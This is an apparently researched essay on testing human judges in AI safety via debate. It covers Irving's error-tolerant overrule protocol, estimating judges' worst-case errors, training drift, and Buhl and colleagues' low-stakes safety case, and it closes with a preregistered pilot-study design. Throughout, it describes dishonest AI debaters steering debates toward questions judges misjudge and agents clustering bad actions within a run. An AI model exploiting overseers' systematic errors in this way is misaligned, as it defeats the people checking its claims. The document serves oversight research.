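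The function doesn't have to be easy to compute. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes Richard Lipton's result for the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n table. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute it, but a tester can check a program's answer with n + 1 calls to the program, because the permanent is a polynomial of degree n. Most problems probably lack this structure. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow essentially ruled out reductions of this type as a general method for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

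To correct human judges in this way, a designer would have to replace a leaf question with questions that look like random draws from the tested distribution, and know how to combine the answers. For example, one leaf question is whether the payment program records a payment's ID before it contacts the card network. Questions about randomly chosen programs would look like ordinary test questions, but their answers would reveal nothing about this program. Rewording the question or splitting it into parts gives relevant questions, but they concern the same retry code, which the judge may misread every time. Nobody has found questions that are both random and relevant enough. Some leaf questions, such as sums, do have algebraic structure, but a computer can answer those without a judge.

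*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to use related questions in debate. If Alice says that a large number has no prime factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she is only pretending to be able to solve such problems. A commenter objected that the copy could say it didn't know. One of the researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similarly difficult, and that they didn't know how to formalise that similarity usefully. The proposal tests Alice's knowledge, not the judge's accuracy, but correcting a judge would require an equally clear account of which questions are related.

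### Searching for the judges' errors

An experimenter can also hire people, or train AI systems, to look for questions that mislead judges. If the search finds a false subclaim that 70% of new judges accept, the judges' error rate on their worst question is at least about 70%. If the search finds nothing, it doesn't put an upper limit on that error rate. By the rule of three, a thousand failed attempts show with 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than 0.3% of the time, but a debater who searches differently might succeed on the first try.

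Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many kinds of misleading question remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds and another finds 10, of which 4 are on the first team's list. The second team found a fifth of the first team's discoveries. If it also found a fifth of all the kinds that exist, there are about 50, and the teams have found 26. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if some kinds are hard for both teams to find.

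The searchers should be at least as capable as the debaters. In their first two studies, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive individual people were, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average. A search by human experts could therefore miss errors that AI debaters would find.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving's error-tolerant protocol, which lets Bob overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions from μ, works as follows:

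1. The debaters receive the question, and the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. The system can show Cliff any leaf question and ask whether to reject the judge's answer. It resets Cliff each time, so his decisions can't depend on earlier ones.
3. The system draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a leaf question that Cliff rejects, Bob decides the answer. Otherwise the judge does.

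The system has to save a copy of Cliff because a list of every question Bob wants to reject would be too long to write out. Alice and Bob can both anticipate Cliff's decisions because they debate after the system has saved him. The check in step 3 takes little effort because it needs no human answers. In a million draws, a Cliff who rejects 0.1% of questions will reject 1,000, give or take about 60.

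If judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of μ, an honest Bob can have Cliff reject exactly those questions and then supply the right answers. Alice then can't win with a false claim by steering the debate towards a rare kind of question that people get wrong. This doesn't depend on C, so an average-case assumption about people protects against the worst question Alice could choose.

The drawback is that a dishonest Bob can overrule correct answers. For example, if ε is 1% and retry code makes up 1% of μ, Bob can overrule every answer about retry code. Alice then cannot show that retried payments are safe unless other evidence, such as account records from test payments, is sufficient by itself.

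Wei Dai's analogy suggests that very few arguments may survive this. In the analogy, an oracle knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If programs are 100 bits long and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overrule the oracle on about 10²⁷ of them. He has seen which program Alice is discussing, so he can target it, which makes even a perfect oracle useless to her.

The same could happen with human judges, because questions about one bank's payment software are a tiny fraction of the questions programmers answer. In general, if the questions relevant to a debate make up less than a fraction ε of μ, Bob can overrule everything. C is then above 1/ε, so an ordinary test of the judges wouldn't guarantee anything either. Irving's protocol would leave the claim unproven, while an ordinary debate might certify a false claim.

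Irving's reply to Dai discussed how to choose ε but did not address the analogy. A designer could limit μ to questions about the software under debate, so that Bob could overrule only a fraction ε of those. But then judges would have to be accurate enough on that software, and someone would have to test this for each new program. Alternatively, the system could save Cliff before revealing the question, so that Bob could not target that question. An honest Bob would then have to predict people's errors on every subject the debate might cover.

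Irving acknowledges that Cliff already has to work out a great deal in advance. Building up his decisions during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same leaf question, so the system can't simply give each branch a share of the allowance. If computing power is also limited, Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and people's errors may not form such a set. Irving suspects that a meaningful guarantee would remain, but he isn't confident.

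### Retesting while the debaters train

When experimenters test judges on leaf questions from the current debaters, C is 1, but it rises as training changes the debaters. Suppose a test shows an error rate below 0.1%, and each day of training can at most double how often any question appears. The bound on the error rate then rises to 3.2% after five days and 51% after nine. Repeating the test would require about 3,000 error-free judgments, which would take six days at 500 a day, and by then the bound would be 6.4%.

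Developers can measure part of this change directly. A language model assigns a probability to any text it might write, so developers can compare how likely the old and new debaters were to produce the same question. Training methods often penalise the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's outputs. But limiting the average doesn't limit the largest ratio. If the error rate was ε under the old debaters and is p under the new ones, all we know is that this average is at least

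p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

If the average is 1 and ε was 0.1%, p could be as high as 22%. A penalty that looks strict can therefore allow judges' errors to become 220 times as common.

Frequent retesting can also miss tactics that debaters rarely use. If a debater asks a misleading question once in 10,000 debates, a sample of 3,000 debates has a 74% chance of missing it. Whether that matters depends on how much damage a single wrong answer can do.

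### Low-stakes and high-stakes use

Buhl and colleagues accept in their safety case sketch that some errors will remain, but argue that a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage, can tolerate them. Their AI agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run. Debates assess every action, and the developers retrain the agent after every k steps.

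They estimate that over T decisions, the agent's total loss compared with an aligned system grows in proportion to at most

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The loss in the first term comes from the delay before retraining corrects new mistakes, and it shrinks per decision as T grows. The second term stays at ρε′ per decision however long training continues. Judges' systematic errors contribute to the second term, because retraining with the same judges doesn't remove them. If k = 1, ε′ = 0.1% and we ignore constants, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and the second is larger from then on.

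The sketch also uses Z, the fewest bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and Z is 10. If 0.1% of actions are bad, independently of one another, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. If the real rate is 1%, the chance is 54%. The average rate would also be 0.1% if the agent behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth, but that tenth run could cause an unacceptable outcome.

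Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the length of the run. They reset the agent so that it can't coordinate across runs, but resetting doesn't stop bad actions from clustering within one run. A designer therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

As a further safeguard, the developers use the agent's paper only if it passes several separate debates. If judges approve 10% of false papers and their errors are random, a false paper has a one in 100,000 chance of passing five debates. But it could pass every time if it relies on a mistake that all the judges share.

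In a high-stakes setting, a single bad action may cause harm that retraining afterwards would come too late to prevent. To keep the chance of any bad action in a run of 1,000 below one in a million, the error rate per action would have to be below one in a billion. Showing this directly would take about three billion judgments without an error.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover high-stakes use, but they suggest ways to extend it. One is to check many candidate actions by debate before the agent carries any of them out. They also think it plausible that people make fewer errors when the consequences are more severe. An experimenter could test this by having specialists rate the damage a wrong answer to each leaf question would cause, then comparing judges' error rates across the ratings. Even if judges made fewer errors on average on the most dangerous questions,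 a debater trying to cause harm would look for the dangerous questions they still get wrong.

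## Combining the tests in one pilot study

Researchers can run most of these tests on the same judges in a single study. In its cognitive science agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks for small trials that would improve the design of later experiments. The plan below is for such a trial. Nobody has carried it out, and its numbers are illustrative.

Eighty programmers train on practice questions and then judge leaf questions about payment code. Each gives 60 verdicts, for a total of 4,800. A verdict is a yes or no with a probability.

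The arguments in these debates have two levels of splitting, each with a stability factor of ρ = 4, so the conclusion can be wrong up to 16 times as often as a leaf answer. The designer wants judges' errors to make the conclusion wrong at most 10% of the time, so judges can be wrong on at most 10%/16, or 0.625%, of leaf questions.

### Allocating the verdicts

| Items | Verdicts per judge | Total |
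|---|---|---|
| 10 leaf questions, each shown twice in identical form | 20 | 1,600 |
| 10 leaf questions, each shown once and then reworded | 20 | 1,600 |
| 5 arguments, with a question about the whole or about one part | 5 | 400 |
| 15 leaf questions with reference answers | 15 | 1,200 |

Repeated questions take up two thirds of the verdicts because every comparison needs two verdicts. The questions come from a pool of 80 leaf questions saved from debates. Twenty judges answer each question twice. Ten of them see the same wording both times, and the other ten see a reworded version the second time.

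All the judges see the same five arguments and answer one question about each. The five possible questions are whether the argument contains an error and, for each quarter of the argument, whether the first error is in that quarter. Rotating the questions among the judges gives 16 answers to each.

The 1,200 questions with reference answers are all different, and only one judge answers each. Half of the questions concern false claims. Running the code determines the correct answer to each question.

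In the experiment described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants each checked 12 court cases against a list of requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. With the same limit, each judge in this pilot would work for up to ten hours, so the experimenter spreads the work over six weekly sessions of ten items. In each of weeks 1 to 4, five of the items are questions that return two weeks later. Items that appear only once fill the remaining places in weeks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Repeats never make up more than half of a session, which makes them harder to notice. The experimenter compares errors in the first two weeks with errors in the last two to see whether judges improve or tire.

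Apart from the planned repeats, no judge should see the same material twice. A judge shouldn't see an argument both whole and in part, two leaf questions from the same debate, or a practice question again in the test. Judges also shouldn't learn any right answers until the study ends. If an item shows both debaters' claims, the experimenter should randomise which comes first, so that the order doesn't consistently favour one side. Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in both orders for this reason.

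### What the plan can detect

If the errors in one judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.02 and each judge gives 60 verdicts, the 4,800 verdicts carry as much information as 4,800/(1 + 59 × 0.02), or about 2,200, independent ones. If all 4,800 had reference answers and no verdict was wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.14%.

Only 1,200 of the questions have reference answers. With 15 per judge and a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same judge, they are equivalent to 1,200/(1 + 14 × 0.02), or about 940, independent questions. The best bound the plan can give is therefore 0.32%, or 0.56% for the 600 false claims alone. Both are within the limit of 0.625%, but arguments with three levels of splitting would need a limit of 0.16%, and this study couldn't show that judges meet it. The correlation of 0.02 is a guess. If it were 0.1, the bound for all 1,200 questions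 would be 0.6%.

One error in the 1,200 raises the bound to about 0.5% and two raise it to 0.67%, so judges pass with at most one. Even judges with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only about two times in three. Judges whose true error rate was exactly at the limit would make 14 or more errors about 4% of the time, so it is reasonable to fail judges who make that many. A total of 2 to 13 errors is inconclusive. Judges who are wrong on 3% of questions would make about 36 errors and almost certainly fail.

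The repeated questions can also show that judges exceed the error limit, without any reference answers. When a judge gives different verdicts on the same question, one of the two is wrong, so an error rate of 0.625% allows changes on at most 1.25% of pairs, or 10 in 800. Twenty changes in either set of 800 pairs would be enough to fail the judges, even if clustering by judge and item doubled the variance. If judges change their verdicts on 9% of identical questions, as in the earlier worked case, at least 4.5% of those verdicts are wrong, and the judges fail individually whatever their results on the other items.

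The comparison between the two sets shows why they failed. To detect a difference between change rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experimenter needs this many pairs of each kind:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rates are 9% on identical questions and 14% on reworded ones, n is about 635 pairs of each kind. The plan has 800, which gives it 88% power to detect this five-point difference if the pairs are independent. If clustering doubles the variance, the power falls to 60%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 1,270 pairs of each kind, which would require more verdicts than the whole study has.

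Suppose individual probabilities for the split arguments have a standard deviation of 0.25. The discrepancy between the parts and the whole, averaged over the five arguments, then has a standard error of about 0.06. The standard error for a single argument is 0.14, so the study could miss a large discrepancy in one argument, or two discrepancies that cancel out in the average.

These calculations account for clustering only crudely. A better method is to simulate the study many times with invented judges and count how often it leads to the right decision. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a version of this method that uses confidence intervals.

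### Showing that an effect is small

If the difference between reworded and identical questions isn't significant, the designer can't conclude that wording doesn't matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was non-significant. The same mistake would be easy to make with debate data. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewriting speeches to include fallacies had no significant effect by itself, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0 percentage points.

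An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is an effect large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. The researcher decides in advance how large an effect would matter, which sets an upper and a lower limit. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

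A textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, gives an example in which two groups of 15 people differ in mood by 0.32 points on average, and the researchers consider anything under 0.5 too small to matter. The difference isn't significant (p = .42), but the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so a difference that matters is still possible. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the difference would be both significant and demonstrably too small to matter.

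The tests can require very large samples. Carro and colleagues had about 90 people per group. By Lakens's formula, they would have needed about 1,670 per group for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy on debated questions and accuracy on related questions differ by less than five points, if the two were really equal. Their power analysis, which called for 20 people in each of ten cells, was for detecting a medium-sized effect.

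In the pilot, rewording can only add to retest noise, so a one-sided test is enough. If rewording has no effect and the change rate is 9%, the plan has a 97% chance of showing that the excess over retest noise is below five percentage points. That chance falls to 80% if clustering doubles the variance. Because an excess of a few points can occur alongside much larger shifts, as in the earlier worked case, such a result helps explain why judges fail but isn't evidence that they are safe.

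### What to fix before the first verdict

The designer should preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The most important part of the plan is the set of thresholds:

| Measurement | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,200 questions with reference answers | 0 or 1 | 14 or more |
| Changed verdicts in either set of 800 pairs | No pass by itself, since judges can be consistently wrong | 20 or more |
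| Average discrepancy for arguments in four parts | 90% interval inside ±0.15 | 90% interval wholly outside ±0.15 |

The limit of 0.15 assumes that the protocol can tolerate an error of 0.05 in each judged probability. Under the noise model, the judged probabilities of four parts then add up to at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 more than the judged probability of the whole.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no other basis for a limit should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Someone designing a debate protocol shouldn't do this, because their budget doesn't affect how much error the protocol can tolerate. If the study is too small to test for effects at the limit the protocol implies, the designer should report that and keep the limit unchanged.

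A study of judges cannot test whether the prover meets the conditions that debate theory places on it. The corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of answers are correct if, on nearly all questions, the prover has stable arguments and knows the answers to its subclaims. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels. For 90% accuracy with ρ = 4 and two levels, that is one question in 3,200. Errors caused by the judges would add to those the theorem allows.

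The plan also has to specify which verdicts count and how to handle timeouts. In the detective study, the researchers excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. The pilot should exclude judges on such grounds only if the training procedure would do the same. When time ran out in the court-case experiment, the software marked any requirement the participant hadn't finished as satisfied. In a debate, that rule would reward a prover for making arguments too long to check.

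The detective study had a preregistered plan, one main hypothesis and a published list of later departures from the plan, with reasons. It corrected its tests of the four kinds of rewriting for multiple comparisons, because any one of four significant results could have supported a claim. The pilot doesn't need this correction for a pass, since judges have to pass every test. Good judges will often fail, however, so the pilot is much better at finding bad judges than at certifying good ones. Perfectly consistent judges have only a 55% chance of passing the test on split arguments, and if their error rate is 0.1%, their chance of passing both that test and the one on reference answers is about 37%.

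### Decisions after a failure

After an inconclusive result, the designer should collect as much additional data as the plan specified before changing anything. After a failure, the experimenter should next find out who makes the errors, and can do this by giving every question that a judge got wrong to ten other judges who haven't seen it.

If the others mostly answer correctly, the problem is with individual judges. If a few people make most of the errors, the designer can replace them. If the errors are spread across judges, and judges change their minds as often on identical questions as on reworded ones, a panel may be enough. When five judges are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. Showing that panels meet the 0.625% limit would still take 478 panel verdicts without an error, which requires 2,390 individual verdicts. Before relying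 on a panel, the designer should also estimate the correlation between judges' errors. On one benchmark in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predictions for juries of language models were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

If judges change their verdicts much more often after a rewording, the designer should change how the arguments are presented, for example by having software put every subclaim into the same plain format. A checklist that makes judges assess the evidence before ruling might also help. In the detective study, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence chose the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those people may have been better judges to begin with, so the designer would have to test the checklist in a randomised experiment.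 If the split arguments are the problem, the designer could set a fixed way of splitting each kind of claim, so that the prover can't choose the split.

When most of the ten other judges make the same mistake, replacing judges won't help. Training might, if the mistake has a teachable cause, such as a misunderstanding about how retries work. Otherwise the designer can bar that class of questions and end any debate that reaches one, with no reward for either side. This leaves some true claims unresolved, and it works only if software can recognise the class even when a debater disguises it. A cruder alternative is to discard verdicts that judges aren't confident about. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

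The designer can also keep the same judges and require less accuracy from them. With one level of splitting instead of two, the arguments would tolerate an error rate of 2.5%, but each leaf question would cover more code. Irving's protocol, which lets a debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers, is another option if debaters can still defend enough true claims under it.

If none of this is possible, the developer has to change the safety claim. With ten errors on the reference questions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.8%, and the conclusion could be wrong up to 29% of the time. The developer could report that figure and use debate only where a few wrong answers do little damage.

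### Retesting repaired judges

Judges who have trained on the questions they got wrong will do better on those questions whether or not they have improved in general. A retest therefore needs new questions, and some untrained judges should answer them too, in case they are easier than the old ones. The retest should include every test, because training that fixes one problem can cause another. For instance, judges who have learned to distrust long arguments may start to reject true claims.

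The designer also needs to run a retest after excluding a class of questions. The designer chose that class because errors happened to fall in it, so the error rate on the remaining questions will look lower than it really is.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of passing judges who are just over the limit, five attempts give them a 23% chance of passing at least once. The designer can set a maximum of five attempts in advance and allow each a 1% chance of a wrong pass. Judges would then have to answer all 1,200 reference questions correctly.

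The new items should come from debaters that have trained against the repaired judges.
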